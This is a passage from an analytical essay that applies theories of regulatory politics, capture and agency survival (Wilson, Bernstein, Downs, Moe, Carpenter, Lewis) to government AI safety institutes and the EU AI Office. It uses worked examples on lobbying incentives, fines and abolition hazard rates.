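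Companies other than developers could also be clients. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, which is critical of the industry's influence, states that companies set, or helped set, many of the standards by which the British and American institutes validated safety. Its example is Scale AI, which announced in February 2025 that it would evaluate models in partnership with the American institute. Scale AI sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it gains from government interest in testing regardless of whether a particular model passes. Such collaboration creates an identifiable group with something to lose, though it does not prove that the institute put the company's interests first.

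The benefits to developers and testing firms move voluntary testing part of the way from majoritarian politics to client politics. They don't do the same for compulsory rules, because a developer that enjoys free advice will still fight a test that can stop it from selling its product.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company can also gain from a rule it dislikes if the rule hurts its competitors more. The economist Bruce Yandle called the resulting alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Two groups that never had to meet both favored these laws. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because they could make money while the legal shops were closed for the day.

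Another essay from the R Street Institute applies the idea to AI. Safety advocates, most of them sincere, are the Baptists. They persuade the public and legislators that AI is dangerous. Legislators who want to act lack technical knowledge, so they ask the large developers for help with drafting. These developers then support rules that are expensive to comply with, because they can afford compliance more easily than smaller firms can.

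A large AI developer could profit from a testing rule that drives out a smaller rival. Suppose complying with the rule costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, and 40 per cent for a start-up with $50 million. If the start-up gives up, and would have taken more than $20 million a year in profit from the large developer, the large developer gains even after paying for its own tests. The rule then has concentrated winners as well as concentrated losers, which makes it interest-group politics. A rule that exempts small developers would not give large ones this advantage.

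The R Street essay opposes government regulation and recommends private governance instead. It explains well why a developer might want a burdensome rule, but it gives no example of a developer that has obtained one. Most of the available evidence suggests that developers want weaker rules. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts, in 17 sessions, about how industry might distort American policy. Most interviewees were more worried that companies would get weak rules or none than that they would get excessive rules designed to keep out competitors. Some cited efforts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and by raising the amount of computing power at which the stricter duties begin. The researchers approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the interviews show what informed outsiders believed. But Google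 and Meta, two of the largest companies in the industry, both lobbied against SB 1047, whereas bootleggers would have supported it or kept quiet.

The industry is nevertheless divided. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, wrote that SB 1047 had exposed divisions within the AI community. One concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that sells access to a model on its own servers can repair a safeguard or switch the model off, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall the copies. A rule requiring either ability could therefore be a nuisance to developers that sell access and amount to a ban on publishing weights. According to Leicht, academics who favour open source and companies outside the leading group kept up most of their opposition to the bill even after its sponsors made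 real concessions.

Other industries may want AI rules for their own reasons. Dean Ball, in an essay summarised by the Alexander Hamilton Institute, predicts that within 10 to 20 years AI will threaten the incomes of doctors, lawyers, teachers and other well-connected groups. If a regulator has power over AI models, these groups will press it to restrict uses that compete with them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work. In an early sign of alliances between such groups and supporters of AI regulation, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047. Leicht thought critics could easily portray the endorsement as an attempt to slow the adoption of AI.

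Ball's argument is about regulators that can block or restrict a model. A teachers' union would gain little from influencing an institute that can only write reports, so his prediction hardly applies to the British and American institutes as they now exist.

### Callander's race between policymakers and industry

Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, adds a reason why the classification may change over time. His *Regulating AI* (2025) starts from a policymaker who wants to serve the public but does not yet know which rules would do so. Some harms show up in a laboratory, but he thinks most become apparent only when people use the technology, so the policymaker has to let the industry grow to learn about them.

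But growth also gives the industry political power. How much power it gains depends on how many voters work for the companies and their suppliers, how sympathetic the public is, how much money the industry has, and where its supporters live. By the time the policymaker has identified the right rules, the industry may be strong enough to stop her from imposing them.

Callander calls this a race. To put it in symbols, write L for the date on which the policymaker knows enough to regulate well and P for the date on which the industry can block her. She succeeds only if

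L < P.

Letting the industry grow faster brings both dates forward and holding it back delays both, so neither policy is certain to help. An institute that finds dangers before a model's release could bring L forward without changing P. Callander does not discuss the institutes, but his argument gives governments a reason to have them. It also suggests a limit to their usefulness, because testers can find out whether a chatbot will give instructions for making anthrax but learn much less about what happens when a hundred million people start using it at work.

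In Wilson's terms, the same proposal can fall under different kinds of politics as the industry grows. While the companies are small and have few lobbyists, a safety rule meets little organised resistance. Once they have organised, the same rule needs a policy entrepreneur to get it adopted. Callander then expects the first companies to use their political power against later ones, for example by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own approach to AI. Later entrants may copy the established approach to protect themselves from such standards, and better approaches may go untried. The conflict is then between companies, as in interest-group politics.

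Callander thinks some conflict of this kind would be healthy. A divided industry is less able to overwhelm a legislature, and companies that lobby against each other reveal things about the technology that policymakers would not otherwise learn. He also recommends giving authority over AI to an independent agency, preferably a new one, before the industry grows too strong. In the United States, such an agency would have some protection from political pressure, because changing the law behind it would take more than a simple Senate majority to overcome a filibuster. An institute that exists by executive decision lacks that protection. Callander admits that the industry might capture a new agency as well.

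His chapter is a short theoretical sketch, with no data on who is ahead. It is useful here mainly as a warning against reading too much into the lack of organised opposition in 2023. That may have meant that the institutes placed little burden on developers, or only that the developers had not yet finished organising.

### Classification by function

Much of the disagreement comes from treating an institute as a single policy. Wilson's scheme, as Gustavsson understood it, classifies changes in policy, and funding a research team is a different change from giving that team a veto. The following table therefore classifies each of an institute's functions separately.

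| Function | Who pays | Who gains | Likely kind of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on AI risks | Taxpayers | Everyone | Majoritarian |
| Voluntary testing | Taxpayers, and developers to a small extent | Everyone, with some extra benefit to developers and testing firms | Majoritarian, with an element of client politics |
| Technical standards | Developers whose practices do not meet the standard | Buyers of AI, and developers who already meet it | Client if the industry agrees on the standard, interest-group if it is divided |
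| Mandatory review before release | Developers | Everyone | Entrepreneurial, or interest-group if some rivals are exempt |
| Enforcement with fines | Developers who break the rules | Everyone, and any organised group whose rights the rules protect | Entrepreneurial or interest-group |

Standards are the hardest to place in Wilson's scheme. A company can ignore a voluntary standard at no cost until customers or courts begin to expect compliance. If every large developer already meets the standard, they all get a free endorsement. If it suits one developer's methods but not another's, both will send lobbyists to the drafting meetings.

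AISI and CAISI mostly do research, voluntary testing and work on standards. Majoritarian politics, with some features of client politics, fits these functions best. Entrepreneurial politics fits the oversight that many supporters of the institutes want, and it would fit the institutes themselves if a legislature gave them power over releases.

That step may look small, because the same experts could run the same tests. The money involved is very different, as another assumed example shows. A developer expects a new model to earn $10 billion a year. A law requires a government review that delays the release by 30 days. The delay defers

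$10 billion × 30/365 ≈ $820 million

in revenue.

A 30-day delay may only postpone revenue. If the model will sell for one year whenever it comes out, the developer receives the same $10 billion a month later, which costs it roughly $75 million at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. If a rival's better model will end its sales on a fixed date, the developer loses the full $820 million it would have earned in those 30 days. The cost probably lies between these figures, and the loss of profit is smaller than the loss of revenue because the developer also avoids a month's expense of running the model.

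Even the smaller figure is several times CAISI's annual budget of about $10 million. Suppose lobbying could raise the chance of defeating the law by ten percentage points. One developer could then spend up to $7.5 million on lobbying and still expect to gain, even if the law affected only one release. With the larger figure, it could spend up to $82 million. Voluntary testing that runs alongside the developer's own preparations doesn't delay the release, so it gives the developer no such reason to lobby.

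The cost also depends on which other developers have to wait. If the law delays every developer equally, the rival's better model also arrives 30 days late, and the cost falls towards $75 million. If the law exempts foreign or open-weight developers, they can win customers during the delay. That gives them a reason to defend the law, and the result is interest-group politics.

A developer might oppose an institute even if the institute has no powers. If the developer believes voluntary testing has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a compulsory 30-day review, its expected cost for one release, on the same figures, is between about $4 million and $41 million. That is enough to pay a few lobbyists to watch the institute, and perhaps to argue that its founding document should rule out any role in release decisions.

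### The EU AI Office

The European Union has already gone further by giving its AI Office, part of the European Commission, the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to demand technical documents, run its own evaluations, require corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate a model before its release and restrict access to it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so the potential cost is largest for the biggest companies.

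The Office used its powers within weeks. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In some, it asked developers about safety, security and independent testing. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

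The requests about training material benefit a concentrated group. Authors, publishers and other copyright holders can use the summaries to find out whether a developer has used their work, and then enforce their rights. Many of them belonged to trade associations long before the AI Act. This part of the Office's work involves a dispute between two industries over money, which is interest-group politics.

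Companies that build products on another company's model are a second such group. They can complain to the Commission if they suspect that the model's developer has broken its obligations. Ordinary citizens have a separate complaints tool, but it does not cover those obligations, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). So the Act gives a formal channel to the businesses, whose losses from a bad model are easy to identify, but not to the much larger public that would suffer in a catastrophe.

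The work on catastrophic risk is closer to entrepreneurial politics. Just before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society organisations sent a letter urging the Commission's leaders to use them "with confidence and resolve", Soares reports. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. These groups spoke for people who had not organised. On the other side, the Trump administration was increasingly critical of the EU's digital rules. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies.

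Developers were divided over the voluntary code that helps them show compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies may have signed because they expected less trouble from the regulator, so their signatures are not proof that they hoped to burden their rivals. Still, the split makes it harder to treat the industry as a single opponent.

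Comparing the Office with AISI and CAISI does not isolate the effect of legal powers, because the AI Act covers far more than frontier models and, as Leicht noted, criticism of the whole law also affects the Office. Some of the hostility would exist even if the Office could not fine anybody. Still, the conflict over the Office follows the pattern in the table, with developers on one side and advocates and organised businesses on the other.

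Developers may fear an order to suspend a model more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could do more damage than a fine. In the earlier example, a model earns $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day. If it is the company's only product, the maximum fine of 3 per cent is $300 million, about what the company would lose in revenue from an 11-day suspension. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes an American bill for an AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. That is less than 1 per cent of the same model's daily revenue, so a developer would have much more reason to fight a power to hold back its model than a power to fine it at that rate.

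## What the theory predicts once the founders leave

Wilson's four kinds of politics explain how a law passes. In chapter 5 of *Bureaucracy* he used them again to describe the interest groups around an agency once it is operating. A client agency deals with one dominant group that favors its goals. An entrepreneurial agency deals with one dominant group that opposes its goals. An interest-group agency deals with rival groups, some favoring its goals and others opposing them. No important group pays steady attention to a majoritarian agency.

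AISI and CAISI fit Wilson's majoritarian type most closely as long as they have no power over model releases. Wilson worried most about entrepreneurial agencies, so his warnings would apply more directly to AISI and CAISI if a legislature gave them that power.

### How an entrepreneurial agency loses its friends

An entrepreneurial law passes because a scandal or crisis makes a scattered public pay attention for a while, but the agency has to go on working for decades. Wilson's account of the danger has four steps:

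1. The supporters turn to other causes. Journalists need new stories, and legislators have already taken the credit. The entrepreneur can often achieve more by starting another campaign than by reading draft regulations. Within two years of the car safety law, Ralph Nader was campaigning about meat inspection and gas pipelines.
2. The regulated industry stays. Its costs recur every year, so it keeps paying lawyers and engineers to follow the agency's work.
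3. The agency depends on the industry for information, because the companies know best what a change would cost and whether it would work. American administrative law adds to this dependence. As the Cato Institute article on reform points out, agencies must take account of the information gathered in their formal proceedings, so decisions depend partly on who takes part.
4. Hostile pressure meets little resistance. An official who proposes a strict rule hears from the industry at once. One who proposes a lax rule hears from almost nobody. Decisions can drift towards the industry without anyone taking a bribe.

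The third step is worse for an AI safety institute than for a car regulator, which can buy a car and crash-test it. An institute can test a released model as any customer can, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model or a version with the safeguards switched off.

### What can prevent capture

Wilson thought several forces could interrupt this sequence. One is the agency's staff, since a new agency with a mission tends to attract people who believe in it. Their career plans also affect how they behave. According to DeLong, Wilson's 1980 book distinguishes between officials who expect to spend their careers in the agency, those who hope it will lead to a better job, and those who care most about the opinion of others in their profession.

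An AI researcher who finds a serious flaw in a famous model will probably gain standing in the profession, and perhaps a job offer from the developer. These rewards encourage thorough testing even when nobody outside the institute asks for it. They give researchers less reason to report that a developer misled the public or should postpone a profitable release.

Officials also fear catastrophe, though agencies differ in what they count as one. DeLong gives two of the book's examples. Drug regulators feared another thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects, while the Civil Aeronautics Board feared the bankruptcy of a major airline. Fear therefore made the drug regulators strict with their industry but made the Board protective of the airlines. For an AI safety institute, the obvious catastrophe is that a model its staff tested later does great harm. Fear of this should keep them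 looking for dangers, but it also gives them a reason never to say publicly that a model is safe.

Advocacy groups can keep watching an agency after the public has lost interest. By the time Wilson wrote, foundation grants let these groups follow an agency for years without a mass membership, and journalists had learned to look for officials who were too friendly with industry. DeLong thought that the spread of capture theory had changed the regulatory politics of the 1960s and 1970s, which would mean that a widely believed prediction of capture can make capture less likely.

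Courts and Congress provided further checks. American judges had made it easier for outsiders to challenge an agency. Power in Congress had spread to many subcommittees, so an agency's critics could usually find a sympathetic chairman. Legislators could also leave officials less room to make concessions. *Regulatory Policy-Making* (Sabatier, 1977) mentions the Clean Air amendments of 1970, which set emission limits for 1975 so low that manufacturers had to develop new technology to meet them.

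These legal checks do little for AISI and CAISI. If no law requires an institute to test a model, an advocacy group cannot sue it for failing to. The British institute also lacks a network of powerful subcommittees to turn to. House of Commons select committees can question its officials and publish criticism, but they do not set its budget.

### Why Wilson did not expect capture as a rule

Wilson thought regulatory agencies were sometimes captured, but not usually. John DiIulio, his former student and textbook co-author, explains part of the reasoning in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012). Wilson thought iron triangles, the comfortable alliances between an agency, one interest group and one congressional committee, had become much less common. A typical agency instead faced what he called "a fiercely competitive collection of critics".

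His other reason was that officials make choices of their own. He wrote in *Bureaucracy* that agencies are "not billiard balls driven hither and yon by the impact of forces and ...". Workload, colleagues' expectations and personal conviction affect what officials do when they have discretion.

Wilson also thought it "unreasonable to assume that only business firms would be able to capture an agency" (1980 introduction, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2013). He argued that if airlines try to capture the Civil Aeronautics Board, professors will try to capture the National Science Foundation. By the same reasoning, AI safety researchers might capture an AI safety institute by steering its grants and tests towards the problems they already study. They have a concentrated interest in its research budget, although they have much less at stake than a developer has in a release.

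An institute that remains majoritarian is more likely to suffer from neglect than from capture. Developers have little reason to attack it, and nobody has much reason to defend it when a finance ministry is looking for savings. It can quickly attract opponents if it targets a particular industry. Wilson discussed the Federal Trade Commission's proposed rules for funeral directors and used-car dealers, which brought organised opposition to an agency whose general mission offended few people. Congress vetoed the used-car rule in 1982.

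### Bernstein's life cycle

In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein argued that regulatory commissions go through roughly the same four stages. The first, gestation, is the campaign for a law, which often lasts twenty years or more. In its youth, the commission is enthusiastic but inexperienced, and companies challenge its powers in court. It reaches maturity when the conflict dies down and legislators lose interest. It then follows precedent and starts to see itself as a manager of the industry. In old age, it mainly protects the industry and its own routines, until a scandal or emergency starts the cycle again.

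Wilson and Bernstein both begin with supporters who leave. Bernstein differs in predicting that agencies decline with age, so officials who behave admirably in an agency's third year will probably have successors who do not in its thirtieth. That makes his theory hard to test on institutes founded in 2023. The institutes were also created with almost no campaign beforehand. If a long campaign gives a young commission its committed supporters, the institutes may have started with few.

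Sabatier notes that Bernstein, in a 1961 essay, judged the empirical grounds for much of the conventional wisdom about commissions to be rather weak. Sabatier also criticised reports, including one on air pollution from Nader's circle, that blamed officials for timidity without mentioning that tougher regulation had almost no organised support. Other studies indicated that federal air pollution officials and Senator Edmund Muskie became willing to act aggressively after working hard to mobilise supporters. An agency that can build a constituency need not decline when Bernstein's theory predicts.

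To measure decline, Sabatier placed an agency's stated goals, its rules and its handling of individual cases each on a scale from letting the industry regulate itself to aggressively protecting the people it harms. AISI and CAISI make no binding rules, but a researcher could adapt the method by comparing their stated goals, the tests they choose to run, and their response when a developer refuses access or ignores a finding. Stated goals alone might not reveal a decline, because an institute could keep ambitious goals on its website for years while quietly accepting every refusal.

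### Public attention and electoral reward

The economist Anthony Downs attributed decline to the public instead of the agency. In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), he argued that public attention rarely stays on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem is serious and unsolved. At the start of his cycle, only experts are worried. Some event then alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost, and interest declines. The problem ends up in "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest", as quoted in Cahn's summary of the theory.

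Downs thought that institutions created during the enthusiastic stage of the cycle nearly always persist after public attention moves on, and often keep having some effect. A problem that has been through the cycle therefore gets more official effort than one that never had public attention. On this view, an AI safety institute would survive but be mostly quiet, with bursts of activity after accidents.

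Downs expected the issue-attention cycle when most people do not suffer from a problem, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is no longer exciting. Catastrophic AI risk meets the first two conditions but meets the third less well, because new models and incidents keep AI in the news.

Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on American federal organisations. Organisational activity peaked either in the period of greatest public concern or in the one immediately after. The institutes' founding fits this pattern, but data on when governments reorganise most cannot establish whether the resulting bodies keep to their tasks.

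Attention matters to an agency because it affects politicians' rewards. Weingast (1978) built a model in which producers dominate an agency once the mass of voters stops rewarding politicians on the issue, and in which a captured agency can recover if those rewards return. An example with assumed figures gives the idea. A legislator represents 400,000 voters, and the industry's help in an election is worth 2,000 votes. If 2 per cent of voters will support her for defending the agency, defending it is worth 8,000 votes and she does so. If the share falls to 0.25 per cent, it is worth only 1,000, and she sides with the industry. The balance tips at

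2,000 / 400,000 = 0.5 per cent.

Voters may like the agency as much as before, but too few of them now consider it when they vote. In this theory, unlike Bernstein's, an agency's age has no effect of its own, so an old agency can become aggressive again within one electoral cycle.

In *Regulation, Reregulation, and Deregulation*, Weingast (1981) explained how legislators exercise this influence without intervening openly. They control budgets and influence appointments, so officials seldom start anything important without their informal approval. A lack of hearings may therefore mean that a committee already has what it wants, and on its own it is poor evidence that legislators have lost interest.

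Committee membership can make matters worse for an agency with diffuse beneficiaries. Members of Congress largely choose their own committees (Weingast cites a finding that more than 80 per cent of new members received one of their first three choices), and they tend to choose subjects that matter in their districts. A committee overseeing AI would therefore probably attract members whose constituents work for developers. No district has an unusual concentration of people who would benefit from avoiding a global catastrophe.

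### Moe on designs that opponents help to write

The theories above describe how a working agency declines. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that much of the damage happens earlier, while politicians are designing the agency. He wrote that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective" (quoted in Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes).

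The group that wins a new agency may lose power at the next election, so it tries to protect the agency from whoever governs next. It can demand detailed legislation, limit the number of political appointees, and place the agency somewhere safe in the government. These protections also make the agency slower and more rigid, which the winners accept so that it can survive.

The winners must also compromise with opponents to get the law through. Opponents want procedures that let them appeal and delay, easy access to the agency for politicians, and a requirement that officials justify each decision with elaborate assessments of its consequences. Moe argued that opponents ask for these things, which can sound like good government, because they expect them to make the agency work less well. He applied the argument to the American agencies for consumer products, workplace safety and the environment.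 He also thought that an agency's first design usually lasts longer and matters more than later changes.

Schlozman similarly argues in *If It Doesn't Work, Maybe Someone Wants It That Way* that American government typically fails because an interested group did not want it to succeed. "Typically" seems too strong, since a small institute trying to measure a technology that changes every few months could fail even if no group wanted it to.

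Moe's theory fits the founding of AISI and CAISI badly, since executives created both without having to bargain over a statute. The institutes therefore avoided procedures designed to slow them down, but they also got no legal protection. The theory becomes more relevant if a legislature writes an institute into statute. Developers could then ask for strict confidentiality rules, a narrow list of permitted tests, or a right to contest findings before publication. Some of these provisions could be reasonable. They would support Moe's prediction only if they came from the institute's opponents and made it harder to report dangers.

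### Carpenter on reputation and Patashnik on investments

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that agencies with weak formal powers can become hard for politicians to control when their officials develop abilities nobody else has and earn the trust of many different groups. Harvey Wiley, for example, built a coalition around his food chemists in the Department of Agriculture. The coalition helped win the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 and then defended his bureau against attempts to restrict it.

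Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010), about the Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes an agency's reputation for getting results from its reputations for technical expertise, protecting the public, and following fair procedures. Different audiences care about different kinds of reputation. A minister may see no use in a clever chatbot test that researchers admire, and may value quick advice that they consider careless.

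This theory describes the best chance AISI and CAISI have of surviving without new powers. Matt Clifford argues that private firms lack secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats, and having that knowledge is the kind of unique ability Carpenter had in mind. If security agencies, developers and researchers all come to rely on an institute's judgement, a government that closed it would annoy people whose cooperation it needs. But the most successful agencies Carpenter studied spent many years building their reputations. An institute may also lose its best staff to companies that can pay them much more, and it would then lose the ability its reputation depends on.

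In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argued that a reform lasts when it changes the politics around it, particularly when people make investments that would lose value if the government reversed it. After airline deregulation, airlines reorganised their routes and new carriers entered the market, so restoring the old system would have been difficult. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but it created no comparable group with a reason to keep the tax code simple, and Congress later added new breaks.

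In his 1975 essay on the bureaucratic state, Wilson wrote that a programme supplying benefits to a particular interest becomes "exceptionally difficult to further alter", as quoted in the University of Vermont notes on the essay. Patashnik's theory applies this to public-interest reforms, predicting that they are vulnerable unless they too come to benefit a particular interest.

Testing firms could supply such an interest, as could insurers or government buyers that came to rely on an institute's reports, or developers that organised their release procedures around its tests. However, the groups most able to save an institute may also be the most able to change what it does. *The politics of deregulation* recounts that when reformers attacked the old American regulatory programmes, the main defenders were the regulated companies. If developers defended an institute in the same way, its budget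 might be secure because it no longer caused them difficulty. Carpenter's route carries less of this risk, provided the institute's reputation depends on several audiences that want different things.

### Founders who lose an election

Nader chose to give less time to cars, and he could return to the subject whenever he liked. Rishi Sunak and President Biden, however, lost control of their institutes on fixed dates to successors who had campaigned against them. The first of Wilson's four steps can therefore happen in a single day when the founder holds office.

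Moe's reasoning suggests that founders who foresee this will try to insulate their agency. Suppose an institute is worth 100 units a year to its founders while they can direct it freely, but only 20 under a hostile successor. A statute would make it worth 80 whoever governs, because it protects the institute but also ties the founders' hands. If q is the chance of losing office, the founders prefer the statute when

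80 > 100(1 − q) + 20q,

which means when q is above 25 per cent. If they expect a friendly successor, under whom the institute would still be worth 90, the right side never falls below 90 and a statute is not worth having.

Labour led Sunak's Conservatives in the polls throughout 2023, so on the first set of figures he should have wanted an Act of Parliament. He did not pass one, perhaps because he expected Labour to keep the institute or because he lacked the time. Biden could not have passed a statute without Republican support, because Republicans controlled the House of Representatives. Founders can therefore leave an institute unprotected either because they expect no danger or because they lack the votes, and the institute faces very different risks in the two cases.

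The value of a statute also varies between the countries. According to the University of Vermont notes, Wilson observed that separated powers make it hard to enact a new programme over objections. The same obstacles make an enacted programme hard to repeal. A British prime minister with a solid majority can usually repeal an Act, but only in public and after a debate, which gives an institute's supporters time to respond.

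A new government rarely needs to abolish an agency to change it. According to *Getting Down to Details*, Reason's review of *Bureaucracy*, Wilson found that the Federal Trade Commission's behaviour depended a great deal on its chairman. Moe adds that presidents want agencies to follow presidential priorities. An institute inside a department, with a head whom ministers can replace, is especially easy to redirect. This may also help it survive, because a new government can use it instead of closing it. A government has fewer reasons to like an agency that is insulated from its control.

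### Predictions for an institute without legal protection

The table applies each theory to a small testing body with no statute, no power to compel and no clientele. Several theories allow for decline, so a budget cut alone would not distinguish between them. It would help to know whether the cut followed a fall in public attention, a change of government or lobbying by developers, and whether anyone tried to stop it.

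| Theory | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Neglect is a greater danger than capture while testing is voluntary. New powers would bring organised opposition, and capture would become likely if staff and outside supporters did not resist. | Developers fight a purely voluntary institute as hard as one with power over releases. |
| Bernstein | An energetic youth gives way over many years to caution and closeness to developers. | The institute is as demanding after several decades as in its first years, without a new scandal to revive it. |
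| Downs | The institute survives quietly when attention falls and becomes more active after incidents. | The government closes it soon after attention falls, or it grows steadily while the public ignores it. |
| Weingast | Developers gain influence when few voters reward politicians for AI safety, and lose it when more voters do. | The institute's treatment of developers stays the same through large changes in what voters reward. |
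| Moe | A new government redirects the institute to suit its own priorities. Any later statute contains limits that opponents asked for. | A new government with different priorities leaves the institute's task alone, or a contested statute gives it strong powers without such limits. |
| Carpenter | The institute keeps its independence only if several audiences think nobody else can do its work. | A government closes or redirects a widely trusted institute at little political cost. |
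| Patashnik | The institute's task erodes, or the government reverses it, because nobody has invested in its survival. | The institute keeps its task and budget through several governments although no group has come to depend on it. |

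## How often agencies are abolished, and why

Two political scientists who checked the common claim that government agencies never die got very different answers for the American federal government.

Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal* (1976) found that 148 of 175 organisations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) used the government's official manual to follow 426 agencies founded from 1946 onwards, and found that 251 of them had ended by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this share as 62 per cent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 per cent, which is the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article.

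| | Kaufman | Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies followed | 175 that existed in 1923 | 426 founded between 1946 and 1997 |
| Part of government | Executive departments | Departments and independent agencies |
| Ended | 27 (15 per cent) | 251 (59 per cent) |
| Ended per 100 agencies per year | About 0.3 | About 3.8 |

The last row adjusts for how long the agencies in each study existed. Lewis's agencies existed for a combined 6,550 years, so 251 deaths is a rate of 3.8 per cent a year. Kaufman's existed for a combined total of roughly 8,100 years, assuming the 27 that ended did so halfway through the period on average. The yearly death rate in Lewis's data is therefore more than ten times as high.

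### Why the two counts differ

Much of the gap probably comes from how Kaufman chose his agencies. He compared two dates, so an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 does not appear in his data. Many of the agencies on his 1923 list had also survived their early years by then.

Comparing lists of agencies from two dates can greatly understate how often agencies close. If a government founds ten agencies at the start of every year, and five of them close after five years while the other five last forever, then after 40 years it will have 200 permanent agencies and 25 short-lived ones. A researcher who lists these 225 agencies and makes a second list 50 years later will find that only 25 of them, or 11 per cent, have closed, although half of all the agencies this government founds close within five years. Another 225 agencies will have been founded and closed during those 50 years without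 appearing on either list.

Lewis also objected that Kaufman studied only agencies inside executive departments. Earlier research suggested that these agencies may be more likely to survive than independent ones.

The rate also depends on how a study defines an agency's death. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government eliminated it with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. Only renaming an agency, or moving it whole into a larger one, did not count. So the British and American AI institutes, both renamed in 2025, would not have counted as dead because of their new names.

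Some of the agency deaths Lewis counts were far from complete. After winning Congress in 1994, Republicans closed the Bureau of Mines and ended most of its work. They also closed the National Biological Service, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the commission's remaining work. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), writing about British public bodies, distinguish between ending an agency and ending its policy.

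Kaufman's figure is a reasonable guide to the prospects of a long-established bureau. The AI institutes are new, so Lewis's figure fits them better, but still not closely. He excluded research institutions and offices too small to appear in the manual, and might have excluded a small testing centre inside a standards laboratory on both grounds.

### Hazard rates

Lewis used a hazard rate to study what makes an agency more likely to end. This rate is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has survived until then.

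The hazard is the share of agencies surviving at the start of a year that close during that year, so it can rise or fall even as total closures grow. If a government founds 100 agencies at the same time and four close in the first year, the hazard that year is 4 per cent. If 12 of the remaining 96 close in the second year, the hazard rises to 12.5 per cent. If 7 of the remaining 84 close in the third, it falls to 8.3 per cent.

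Lewis estimated how various conditions multiply the hazard, using a standard method called a Cox model:

hazard = baseline × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …).

Each x equals 1 if a condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and each b measures how much that condition affects the hazard. Lewis estimated b at 0.52 for a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Such a president multiplies the hazard by e^0.52, or about 1.7 (Lewis gives the increase as 67 per cent).

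If an agency's risk of abolition were 3 per cent a year, a 67 per cent increase would raise it to 5 per cent. The agency's chance of surviving ten years would fall from 74 per cent to 60 per cent.

### Changes of party

Lewis expected an agency's opponents to try to abolish it once they gained power. One of his examples is the Bureau of Agricultural Economics, a research body in the Department of Agriculture. It had angered members of Congress with its cotton price forecasts and Southern conservatives with its survey of a Mississippi community. The Farm Bureau Federation, a conservative farmers' organisation, had consistently opposed it. When Eisenhower became president in 1953, his agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and divided its work between two other agencies.

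The data support him. Apart from the effect of a president from the other party, the hazard of abolition was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, because an agency's defenders then had no branch from which to block its closure. A new majority in the House of Representatives had no clear effect on its own. An agency was most at risk when one party had held both the presidency and Congress at its founding and the other party now held both. Lewis put the combined increase in the hazard at 236 per cent, but the coefficients he prints imply a hazard nearly five times as high, because effects in this model multiply.

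CAISI has met several of these conditions since January 2025. It has no statute, the president is not from its founder's party, and the president's party controls Congress. On Lewis's estimates, this makes its risk of abolition almost seven times that of an agency with a statute, a president from its founder's party and a divided government. If the safer agency's risk were 1.5 per cent a year, CAISI's would be about 10 per cent. It would then have roughly an 80 per cent chance of surviving two years, so its survival so far is weak evidence against Lewis's estimates.

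Lewis's measure of an "unfriendly" president is crude because it records only the party. A president may like an agency that the other party founded, or dislike one that their own party founded. Lewis repeated the analysis with estimates of how far presidents and members of Congress differed in ideology, and again found a higher risk of abolition when the president's views were far from the founder's.

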